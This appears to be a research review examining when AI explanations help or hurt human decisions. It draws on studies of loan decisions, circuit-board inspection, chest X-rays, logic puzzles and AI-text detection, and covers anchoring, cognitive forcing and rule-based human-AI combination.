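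Both projects excluded people who failed a short comprehension test. This removed about a third of those who started the first online experiment and nearly half of those who started the second. The findings therefore describe people who can read the displays, and many ordinary users may not get past the first step of the five-step chain.

### Right answers that turned wrong

None of these experiments separates an explanation's effect on trust from its effect on understanding. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, where 200 people judged whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Everyone saw an AI's answer for each of twelve cars, and 102 people also saw SHAP attributions. The AI was originally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right in only half of the cases participants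 saw.

The researchers counted how often the AI led participants to switch from a wrong answer to a right one (a helpful switch) or from a right answer to a wrong one (a harmful switch). Across both groups, participants averaged 0.60 helpful switches and almost exactly one harmful switch in twelve decisions. Afterwards, they rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

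A statistical model of these ratings suggests that transparency had opposing effects on harmful switches. People who found the AI more transparent made fewer of them, once the model had allowed for trust and responsibility (a coefficient of −0.255). But they also thought the AI more competent and more responsible for the result, and both beliefs went with more harmful switches:

- through trust in its competence: 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211
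- through responsibility: 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217

The total is −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173, a small increase in harmful switches. Responsibility is the new idea here. An officer may understand a score, see nothing wrong with it, and check less carefully because the decision now feels partly the system's.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can act as a persuasive cue, but their evidence is weaker than the coefficients suggest. They randomly assigned who saw explanations, but they only measured trust and responsibility, and did so after the twelve decisions. Following the AI many times might well have led people to report more trust. Explanations also raised perceived transparency only modestly (0.192), so the model implies an effect on harmful switches of about 0.192 × 0.173 = 0.03. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105,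 which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. The experiment offers a plausible account of how explanations might do harm, but it doesn't show that these explanations did.

### What people say they use

In an experiment reported in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 participants accepted or rejected eight loan applications, either alone, with an AI's advice, or with that advice and one of four kinds of explanation. The 192 who saw explanations ranked what had mattered to their decisions. They put the facts about the applicant first, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last. This is the opposite of what we might expect if they had adopted the AI's views wholesale.

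Their decisions suggest otherwise. The odds that a participant agreed with the AI were more than three times as high when it reported high confidence as when it reported low confidence. This may be partly because the confident predictions concerned clearer cases, on which people would have agreed anyway. But the researchers had chosen the eight cases so that only two of the four confident predictions were right, compared with three of the four unconfident ones, so agreeing more with the confident predictions was not a sign of good judgement. People may sincerely believe that they decided on the facts and still have relied on the AI.

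The experiment also tested whether some people are more likely to judge the attributes for themselves. Need for cognition, a personality trait measured by questionnaire, is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. If careful analysis makes attributions more useful, people high in this trait should benefit more from them.

Cau and Spano split participants at the median need for cognition score. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how difficult they found the task, and they ranked the information in the same order. The accuracy estimate rules out a large effect. If people low in need for cognition were right 60% of the time, the result is compatible with anything from about 56% to 65% for those high in it.

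The earlier results that Cau and Spano review are mixed. In a study of nutrition decisions, people high in need for cognition learned more from explanations that came without a recommendation. In one study of music recommendations, explanations raised the confidence of people low in the trait and lowered it for those high in it, but a follow-up found no such effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign in their hardest mazes that the trait changed how explanations affected overreliance. Cau and Spano suspect that differences between people high and low in the trait fade as tasks become more complex. A high need for cognition may also do little to help someone who doesn't know what makes a good borrower. Cau and Spano's participants reported almost no experience with loan decisions, so even those highest in the trait had few weights of their own to compare with the AI's.

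## On which tasks do explanations raise accuracy?

Experienced loan officers might have gained more from the explanations than the novices in Cau and Spano's study did, and the novices might have gained more on a more familiar task. Results differ widely between tasks. Some researchers have averaged the results across tasks, and others have looked for what distinguishes the tasks where explanations help.

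### The average effect

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

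People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI's suggestions came with explanations made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to the type of task, the relative skill of person and AI, and how they divide the work.

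Their data are not ideal for judging explanations, though. An experiment with explanations may use X-rays while one without them uses house prices, and the difference between the tasks can hide any effect of the explanations. It is better to compare people within one experiment who saw the same suggestions with and without explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 68 such comparisons with about 7,700 participants. He considered attributions, examples and counterfactuals, so his average is a fairly direct estimate of what tracing adds, but it is of little use for judging narrative explanations.

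Explanations raised accuracy by g = 0.09 over the suggestion alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). With the same standard deviation of 10 points, that is about one more correct decision in every hundred. This may be an overestimate, because the average gain was larger in studies with a high risk of bias (0.28) than in those with a low risk (0.05). When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Attributions did slightly better (0.11) than examples (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02), but these differences could easily be due to chance.

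The average effect can be small even when explanations have large effects on particular tasks. If explanations raised accuracy by ten points on half of all tasks and lowered it by eight on the other half, the average gain would be one point. Haag's data offer only limited support for this pattern. Removing five outliers from the 68 comparisons barely changed the average, but it cut the share of variation that chance could not explain from 50% to 15%. Most of the explanations seem to have made little difference, and only a few made a large one.

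Overall accuracy can also hide opposite changes within a single experiment, when people follow more of the AI's correct suggestions but catch fewer of its errors. Whether the two cancel out depends on how accurate the AI is. Haag couldn't test whether the AI's accuracy mattered, partly because most studies didn't report enough about such factors.

### Experiments that told people the right answers

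In most experiments, participants never learn whether their decisions were right, so they can't find out which explanations to believe. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed Vaccaro and colleagues' 74 papers and found only ten in which participants got this feedback. They then compared how well the person and AI performed together with how well the better of the two performed alone.

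| Experiments in which people saw explanations | Number of results | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

When people saw no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. For example, a loan officer who sees which of her past applicants defaulted could discover that the bank's scores are inaccurate whenever they are based on the applicant having a steady job.

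This is plausible, but none of the ten papers assigned some people to receive feedback and others not to. The sample is also less varied than it looks, since the task list in the 2025 preprint of the same paper shows that 36 of the 98 results with feedback come from the beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions that Bansal and colleagues used. On the beer reviews, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone, but they were just as accurate when people saw the AI's confidence and no explanation. People and the AI were about equally accurate on that task, which may have mattered more than feedback. But Berger and colleagues checked whether relative skill and other study features explained the pattern, and its direction stayed the same each time.

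### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues' experiments show how much the task can matter. In their visual puzzles, known as RAVEN matrices, a grid of shapes has one piece missing and people choose the missing piece from eight options. The 27 students who saw the AI's answer and then an explanation became more confident but no more accurate. A further experiment gave separate groups of 20 people different kinds of help:

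- the AI's answer alone;
- the answer with a few lines of reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet;
- the answer with a heatmap;
- the answer with the AI's probability for each of the eight options.

Everyone solved ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. Nothing added to the AI's answer significantly improved on the answer alone. Accuracy and error recovery were highest with the probabilities, and error recovery was lowest with Claude's reasoning. The differences in error recovery were just short of statistical significance (p = .055). Each group saw only 80 wrong suggestions (20 people × 4). If people recovered from about half of them, the true rate could easily be 11 points higher or lower.

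The groups also saw different puzzles. Cohen and colleagues wanted each group to see six right AI answers and four wrong ones, so they chose each group's puzzles from those that its AI had solved or failed. Claude supplied the answers for the group that read its reasoning, and a neural network called DCNet supplied the answers shown with heatmaps and probabilities. A puzzle that Claude gets wrong may be easier or harder for people than one that DCNet gets wrong, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the puzzles.

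Results were very different on the law-school questions, which come from the LSAT admission test and ask people to reason about a short written argument. ChatGPT-5 answered 60% of them correctly, so someone who copied every answer would have scored 60%. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%. By the accuracy formula, people with explanations lost 6.5 points by rejecting 10.8% of the correct answers (0.6 × 10.8) but gained 19 by correcting 47.5% of the wrong ones (0.4 × 47.5), so they achieved complementary performance. No other group beat 60%. People who saw only the answers must have rejected at least 19% of the correct ones, because otherwise they would have scored above 48.5% even without correcting any errors. The explanations therefore also made people accept correct answers more often.

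The gap in accuracy is too large to blame on chance, even with 20 people per group. If we pair a random person from the group with ChatGPT-5's explanations with a random person from any other group, the chance that the first scores higher exceeds the chance that she scores lower by at least 70 percentage points. The gap in error recovery is less certain, because the paper reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error.

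Cohen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the form of the explanation. A reader can compare a sentence about an argument directly with the argument, but she has to translate a sentence about shapes into a picture before she can use it, which takes up working memory. The maze experiments fit this account, since a path drawn on the maze helped people and the same path described in words did not. Haag draws on cognitive fit theory, an older version of the idea, which holds that people solve problems better when the form of the information matches the task.

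Other differences between the two tasks could also have produced the contrast. ChatGPT-5 is a newer model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and may have written better explanations. The researchers also asked it for a sentence or two on each of the four options and its confidence in each, whereas they had asked Claude only for the logic behind its best choice. A reader who sees the case for every option can notice that a rejected one sounds stronger. Guessing was also easier on the law-school questions, where someone who rejects a wrong answer and picks another at random is right one time in three, compared with one time in seven on the puzzles.

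Cohen and colleagues showed another group explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, which were based on a preparation book. These explanations had not significantly helped in the original experiment, and here people did significantly worse with them than with ChatGPT-5's. Whether an explanation helps therefore depends on more than the task, since two sets of written explanations for the same kind of question had very different results.

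The first version of the paper, from April 2026, concluded that narrative explanations can make people more confident and more reliant on AI without improving joint performance, and can sometimes make it worse. It also recommended a policy called selective automation, which accepts the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities are more than 10 points apart and otherwise keeps the person's answer. The more cautious August revision says that different tasks need different kinds of support. It presents selective automation only as a benchmark, because the researchers had calculated its score from the probability group's answers.

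### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Some of the best evidence that explanations help comes from people doing their own jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland to inspect pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100, where anything below 90 suggested a defect. One group also saw a heatmap of where the board differed from a faultless one. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had one. They all saw a similar score, and one group also saw a heatmap.

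The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards that workers caught and the share of good boards that they passed. Workers therefore couldn't score well by passing every board.

| | Boards, score only | Boards, score and heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct suggestions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
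| Wrong suggestions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory, both shares rose, as the information-processing view predicts. Workers took about five seconds per board with or without heatmaps, and 73.1% of those with heatmaps had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI's 95.6%.

However, the AI's published detection rates imply that it misjudged only five boards out of 200. Of the gain in ordinary accuracy, therefore, 0.975 × 5.1 = 5.0 points came from workers following more of the correct suggestions, and only 0.025 × 10.5 = 0.3 came from overruling more of the wrong ones. The way the AI's score was presented may have led workers to reject correct suggestions. A board that scores 85 out of 100 sounds fine, but the score meant that it was probably defective. The heatmap would have made this clear by marking the suspect part.

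The radiologists' accuracy also improved with heatmaps, because false alarms fell from about 32% of healthy X-rays to 23%. Both groups caught 90.4% of lesions. The share of the AI's mistakes that radiologists overruled was seven percentage points lower with heatmaps, but here too the AI was wrong on only five images, so the difference could reflect the particular X-rays.

Radiologists with heatmaps had slightly higher balanced accuracy than the AI, which scored 82.2%, but their ordinary accuracy was well below the AI's, at about 79% against 90%. The ranking differs between the two measures because the AI raised few false alarms but was less likely than the radiologists to detect a lesion, missing two of the seven.

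Elsewhere in medicine the evidence is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found positive results in 76 of 87 studies that compared people working with and without AI. Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of explanations, and the review reports that explanations and statements of uncertainty had both good and bad effects. Senoner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations added only 1.5 points. They suspect that its participants trusted the AI less because they had also seen a version with a systematic bias. That may be right, but a trace should be most useful when an AI has a hidden bias. In Senoner and colleagues' own experiments, the AI was right on at least 90% of the images, so people had few mistakes to catch.

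### Hints trained on human decisions

Developers usually train language models to give right answers or to write text that people like, but neither kind of training guarantees that a model's explanations will help people decide. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model directly on whether people decided correctly after reading its explanations. In the main task, people judged whether a short text came from a person or an AI. Half of the texts were Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release, and the other half were versions of the same posts that GPT-5.4 had rewritten from a summary.

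The explanations gave no verdict. They were short lists of hints, such as to look for neatly balanced emotional phrases. The researchers first used hints from three leading models and collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who were right only 51.3% of the time. From these decisions they trained a small predictor of how people would respond to a given text and set of hints. They then trained a language model, Qwen 3.6, to write hints that would earn a high reward:

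reward = log P(person decides correctly | text, hints)

The researchers also subtracted small penalties for long hints and for moving too far from the original model. Because of the logarithm, raising a reader's chance of being right from 20% to 30% counts about three times as much as raising it from 70% to 80%, so training favors improvement on the texts people most often get wrong. Given two sets of hints for the same text, the predictor picked the one that had led to better decisions only 64.1% of the time, counting ties as half.

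In the final experiment, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions about new texts. Estimated accuracy was 50.2% for people who saw only the text, 51.2% for those who saw hints from the untrained model, and 63.8% for those who saw hints from the trained model. The best alternative was a model trained in the same way on decisions made by a language model instead of people, and its hints led to 55.2% accuracy. Training on hints that people said they preferred raised accuracy no more than that.

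The trained hints raised accuracy from 45.4% to 60.8% on AI-written texts and from 55.0% to 66.7% on human-written ones, so the gain did not come only from people labelling more texts as AI-written. The hints also raised accuracy on a second task, in which people read a speech from the US Congress and guessed the speaker's party. Accuracy was 50.7% with the speech alone, 51.2% with hints from a model that had seen examples of good and bad hints, and 61.7% with the trained hints.

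These gains are large by the standards of this field, but they are not evidence for tracing. The training does not reward the model for reporting how it would classify a text, so the model may have learned to hint at the answer instead. Shu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge which kind of author each set of hints implied. For AI-written texts, the trained hints implied an AI author 81.4% of the time, compared with less than 40% for every other method. A reader who accepted the implied answer would become more accurate without learning to recognise AI writing.

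The experiment also had no group that saw a plain verdict, so the gain of 13.6 points is over no help at all. When a language model took the readers' place during the first stage, it was right 76.4% of the time. If that rate held for the new texts, people who copied its answers would have done much better than people who read the trained hints.

### Three conditions compared

These results suggest three conditions under which an explanation might raise accuracy: users can check it against the case, it supplies something they lacked, and they know enough to judge it. The table applies them to the main examples. The judgements in the middle columns were made with the results already known, which is also a weakness of Fok and Weld's table of earlier experiments.

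| Task and explanation | Can users check it? | Does it supply something they lacked? | Do they know enough to judge it? | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards, heatmap | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7.7 points (balanced) |
| Chest X-rays, heatmap | Partly | Yes | Yes | 4.7 points (balanced) |
| Law-school questions, ChatGPT-5's reasons | Yes | Yes | Mostly | 24 points |
| Visual puzzles, Claude's reasons | With difficulty | Unclear | Partly | None |
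| Beer reviews, highlighted words | Yes | Hardly | Yes | None |
| AI-written texts, trained hints | Partly | Yes | No | 13.6 points, over no help |

Every gain in the table came from an explanation that supplied something people lacked. The beer reviews met the other two conditions but showed no gain, as expected from their low human-complementary value. Guo and colleagues recommend testing people without explanations first, then choosing the explanations that add most to what they already know. Shu and colleagues' training does something similar by trial and error.

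However, explanations don't always raise accuracy, even when people have a lot to learn. Students who worked on the visual puzzles alone were right only 37% of the time, yet seeing Claude's reasons with its answers helped them no more than seeing the answers alone. An explanation has to supply what people are missing in a form they can use in the time they have.

Whether users can check an explanation seems to matter most for catching the AI's errors. The factory and X-ray experiments had nearly the same design and used experienced professionals, but with heatmaps the factory workers caught more of the AI's errors and the radiologists caught fewer. A worker who sees a bright patch on the heatmap can compare that spot with a picture of a faultless board and see whether the part is there. A radiologist who looks where the heatmap points may find a faint shadow that could be a lesion or a blood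 vessel. The radiologists' overall accuracy still rose because the AI was usually right and they followed it more often. MIT Solve's screeners, who could not look up whether a proposal was "good enough", also overrode fewer mistakes when they had a narrative explanation.

Readers can sometimes confirm what an explanation says about a text without being able to tell whether the answer is right. For example, a hint to look for informal language such as "pumped" is easy to check, but a reader who finds it still doesn't know whether people or AIs write like that more often. Untrained hints had this problem, and readers given them did hardly better than chance.

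Surprisingly, heatmaps helped people without factory experience almost as much as they helped workers. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the workers. The picture of a faultless board probably made up for the online participants' lack of experience. Users need enough knowledge to judge the explanation they are given, and a good display can provide some of it. For example, a bank might show a loan officer how often applicants with a given attribute have repaid, next to the weight the system gave that attribute.

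Knowledge of the task matters more for outperforming the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). They describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own accuracy. On pictures of birds, people's accuracy rose from 81% alone to 90% with the AI, higher than either achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

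The readers who judged AI-written texts gained without such knowledge, but their gain depended on the hints being correct. For nearly a fifth of the AI-written texts, the trained hints did not imply that an AI was the author. Readers who did no better than chance on their own had little basis for catching those mistakes.

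## Does forming one's own judgement first make explanations more useful?

Users usually see an AI's suggestion together with the case, before they have thought about either. If explanations fail because people don't reflect on them, showing the suggestion later might help. A loan officer, for example, could read the file and form her own view before seeing the AI's score. Alternatively, she could see the explanation but never the score, or she could answer without seeing any of the system's output, and a rule would combine her answer with the score.

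### Anchoring and independent evidence

Anchoring is the tendency of a first figure or answer to pull later judgements towards it. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimate what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although everyone could see that the wheel had nothing to do with Africa. A score from a bank's system is a far more reasonable starting point, so its pull may be stronger.

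Anchoring matters because a judgement made before seeing the suggestion is a second piece of evidence. Suppose an officer is right about 70% of applicants, the system is right about 80%, and their errors are unrelated. If each judges alone and they agree, the chance that they are right is

0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 90%

If she sees the system's answer first and copies it half the time, the figure falls to 84%. If she always copies it, her agreement adds nothing and the figure is 80%. For a related reason, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) collected people's choices before showing them an AI's recommendation, to separate the AI's influence from existing agreement.

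However, someone who has already committed to an answer may cling to it. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants made emergency medical decisions against a countdown clock. They changed only three of the 58 answers they had given before a wrong recommendation appeared. Nearly half of those 58 answers were also wrong, so resisting the recommendation often didn't lead to a correct decision. One participant said the recommendation was mostly "confirming what I planned already".

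*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors worked on difficult diagnostic cases, some consulting an AI before answering and some afterwards. The AI was a version of GPT-4 that critiqued both its own reasoning and the doctors'. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when they consulted the AI after answering, and 85% when they consulted it first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's view first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. The AI alone averaged 87%, so being influenced by it did not generally harm doctors' answers on these cases.

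The trial also found that the AI anchored on the doctor's answers. The researchers had instructed it to analyse each case before considering those answers, but in a sample of cases it listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it hadn't. A language model therefore gives an independent second opinion only if it hasn't seen the doctor's diagnoses.

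### Designs that make people stop and think

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and enforced pauses, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, to interrupt snap judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these functions with AI suggestions. In the first, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for both.

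The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanations gave the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each replacement. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so participants could catch the mistake by looking carefully at the picture.

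| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled error recovery, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because forcing came with lower accuracy when the AI was right. The accuracy formula implies that in those cases people chose the right ingredient roughly 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. The loss of about five points on these meals nearly cancelled out the 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong.

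The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first caused the improvement. A half-minute delay may have worked as well as a written answer.

People found the forcing designs more complex. On average they also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences were not significant. Buçinca and colleagues gave more weight to a correlation in which participants did best, on meals the AI got wrong, with the designs they trusted and preferred least. This correlation may partly reflect differences between people rather than designs, because someone who distrusts an AI will reject more of its mistakes under any design.

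Forcing seemed to help people high in need for cognition (the enjoyment of effortful thinking) more than others. On meals the AI got wrong, they chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2% without it. For people low in the trait, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the ingredient alone, by 21 and 17 percentage points respectively, and both gains were significant. People high in need for cognition also gave forcing lower marks for trust and preference, while the others rated both kinds of display about the same.

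### Later tests of forcing

Results since then have been mixed. In two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Some saw a full explanation of the AI's solution, while others saw only part of one and were left to work out the rest. The partial explanations reduced overreliance on the AI.

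*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks. Participants answered questions about the AI's plan before reviewing its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Asking what would happen if a key step changed was less effective, although participants considered it more helpful. Asking both kinds of question was no better than asking about assumptions alone.

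*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. Its 108 participants answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone, then with an AI's answer, then with one of six kinds of further help. Neither reflective questions from the AI nor asking users for their own feedback significantly improved accuracy. With only 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

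Its counts of changed answers are more informative, because everyone had answered first. When the AI was wrong, participants who had been right gave up their answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When the AI was right, participants who had been wrong switched to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%). The questions differed between the two situations, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, people who could tell good advice from bad would have switched far more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong, so committing to an answer did not give participants that ability.

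De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested forcing within single sessions. An officer who has to click through the same reflective question forty times a day may soon stop reading it.

### Showing the explanation without the suggestion

A user who receives an explanation but no answer has to think about the explanation to benefit from it. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether explanations without answers lead to better decisions and to learning. They took learning as a sign that people had really processed the information.

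Participants compared two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each fact about food, such as avocados being high in fat, came up in three questions. The first measured what people already knew, the second came with help, and the third, without help, measured what they had learned. The researchers expressed each improvement as a share of the improvement possible, so someone who went from 50% right to 75% would score 0.5. They tested each design in a separate experiment with 221 to 268 people, comparing it with a baseline in which people learned only whether their answer was right.

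| Help on the second question | Improvement with the help | Learning on the third question | Learning in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation together | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three designs improved decisions while the help was on the screen. Only people who saw the explanation without a suggestion learned more than the baseline, and a replication confirmed this. The researchers were surprised that answering first produced no extra learning. They suggest that this design may reduce overreliance by making people reflect on what they already know and trust it more, without making them combine it with the AI's information. That would also fit the meal experiment, where catching more errors seems to have meant also rejecting more good advice.

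The AI in Gajos and Mamykina's study was always right, so the study doesn't show whether people who see only an explanation would catch a false one. People high in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone (0.388) than people low in it (0.255).

The explanations were facts about food, not traces of how an AI had reached an answer. It would be hard to show attributions without also revealing the AI's suggestion. If the officer sees that income added 40 points and a steady job 20, she can add up the points and recover most of the score that the bank meant to withhold.

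*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes a related objection to forcing in general. Even if the system withholds its decision, its explanation covers only the option it would recommend, and a person weighing several options needs evidence about the others. The paper proposes "hypothesis-driven" support, in which users explore the evidence for and against each option.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) tested this proposal on 290 people who judged whether a theme was present in a text. Some received a recommendation, with or without explanatory information, and others explored the evidence and its uncertainty without one. The title gives the result. To see how equal performance can hide a bias, let H be how often someone reports the theme when it is there, and F how often she reports it when it isn't. Her bias is

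c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Someone with H = 84% and F = 50% is right about two thirds of the time if half the texts contain the theme. So is someone with H = 50% and F = 16%. But c is −0.5 for the first person, who is quick to see the theme, and +0.5 for the second, who is slow to. A bank whose officers made such a shift would approve different people without any change in its overall accuracy.

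### Combining separate judgements by rule

If people use suggestions badly even after answering first, one remedy is not to show them the suggestion at all. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose the following procedure for yes-or-no decisions:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case without seeing the person's answer.
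3. If they agree, their answer is final.
4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without the AI's help, and her answer is final.

If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all errors are independent, then

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person chooses that answer, and where only the AI is right and the second person chooses the AI's answer. With h = 0.75 and a = 0.8, the result is 86%, higher than either alone. The gain shrinks when people and the AI make the same mistakes. It should be largest when each has information the other lacks, such as the AI's long record of past cases and a person's experience.

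The follow-up *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with ordinary AI advice. It used data from earlier experiments to calculate the decision the tree would have produced for every possible pair of unaided participants, instead of running the tree live. The tree was more accurate than advice without explanations in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Four of the datasets also included advice with explanations, in 16 conditions. The tree did better in 11 of these, about the same in two and worse in three.

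Of the tree's 11 wins in 16 comparisons, only four are fairly solid wins over explained suggestions. In those four, the chance that the tree's advantage exceeded one percentage point was between 80% and 93%. One of them involved dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer, who had done no better with explanations than with the AI's answer alone. In four other wins, the chance was only 51–55%. In the remaining three, people had seen an explanation but no suggestion, so the tree used an AI answer that they never received.

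All three losses came from Lai and Tan's fake hotel reviews, on which unaided people were close to guessing. Whenever the first person and the AI disagreed, the deciding judgement was therefore close to a guess. With h = 0.5 and a = 0.87, the formula gives 68.5%, compared with 72.5% for people who saw the AI's answer with a heatmap. The tree's largest loss, six points, was to a display that gave the AI's answer and stated the AI's accuracy. The rule depends on people's skill at judging cases instead of their skill at judging advice, and these participants lacked both skills.

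Where people do have some skill, the tree wins because they are stubborn. Across the ten datasets without explanations, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. Second people in the tree, who didn't know what the AI had said, sided with it 71% of the time when it was right and against it 47% of the time when it was wrong. Applying these rates to the example above gives

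- advice: 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.34 = 78.8%
- tree: 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.47 + 0.20 × 0.71 = 81.3%

The tree still performs better, but falls well short of the 86% it would reach if people's errors were independent of the AI's. People evidently tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI.

These rates also show that when the AI was wrong, the tree was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who received advice. The tree was still more accurate overall because it was right about 10 points more often when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time. An organisation that mainly worries about bad suggestions would therefore have reason to prefer advice over the tree.

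The tree also needs a second person in 20–49% of cases, depending on the dataset, whereas the advised participants worked alone. Part of the tree's advantage may come from that extra person. Nobody took part in a live tree, so the data can't show whether people would judge less carefully if they knew a colleague would settle any disagreement.

### What a vote leaves out

In the tree, nobody examines the AI's reasons. This protects people from anchoring and from adopting the system's weights, and Berger and colleagues argue that it may also keep their skills from fading. But the officer can't learn from a system whose output she never sees. Gajos and Mamykina's baselines suggest a partial remedy, because people learned about as much when they answered first and then saw an explanation and whether they had been right as when they saw an explanation alone before answering. A bank could give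 its officers the same feedback once it knows which loans were repaid, though that may take years.

A vote also loses information that only one voter has. Suppose the first officer knows that an applicant's steady job ended last week and votes to refuse. The system still has the job on file and votes to lend. The second officer sees the same outdated file and will probably vote to lend too, so the first officer is outvoted despite knowing the decisive fact. She could attach a note, but then the second officer would no longer judge independently, and a confident note might sway her even if it were wrong. With ordinary advice and a faithful trace, the first officer could have seen that the score depended on the job and overruled the system herself.

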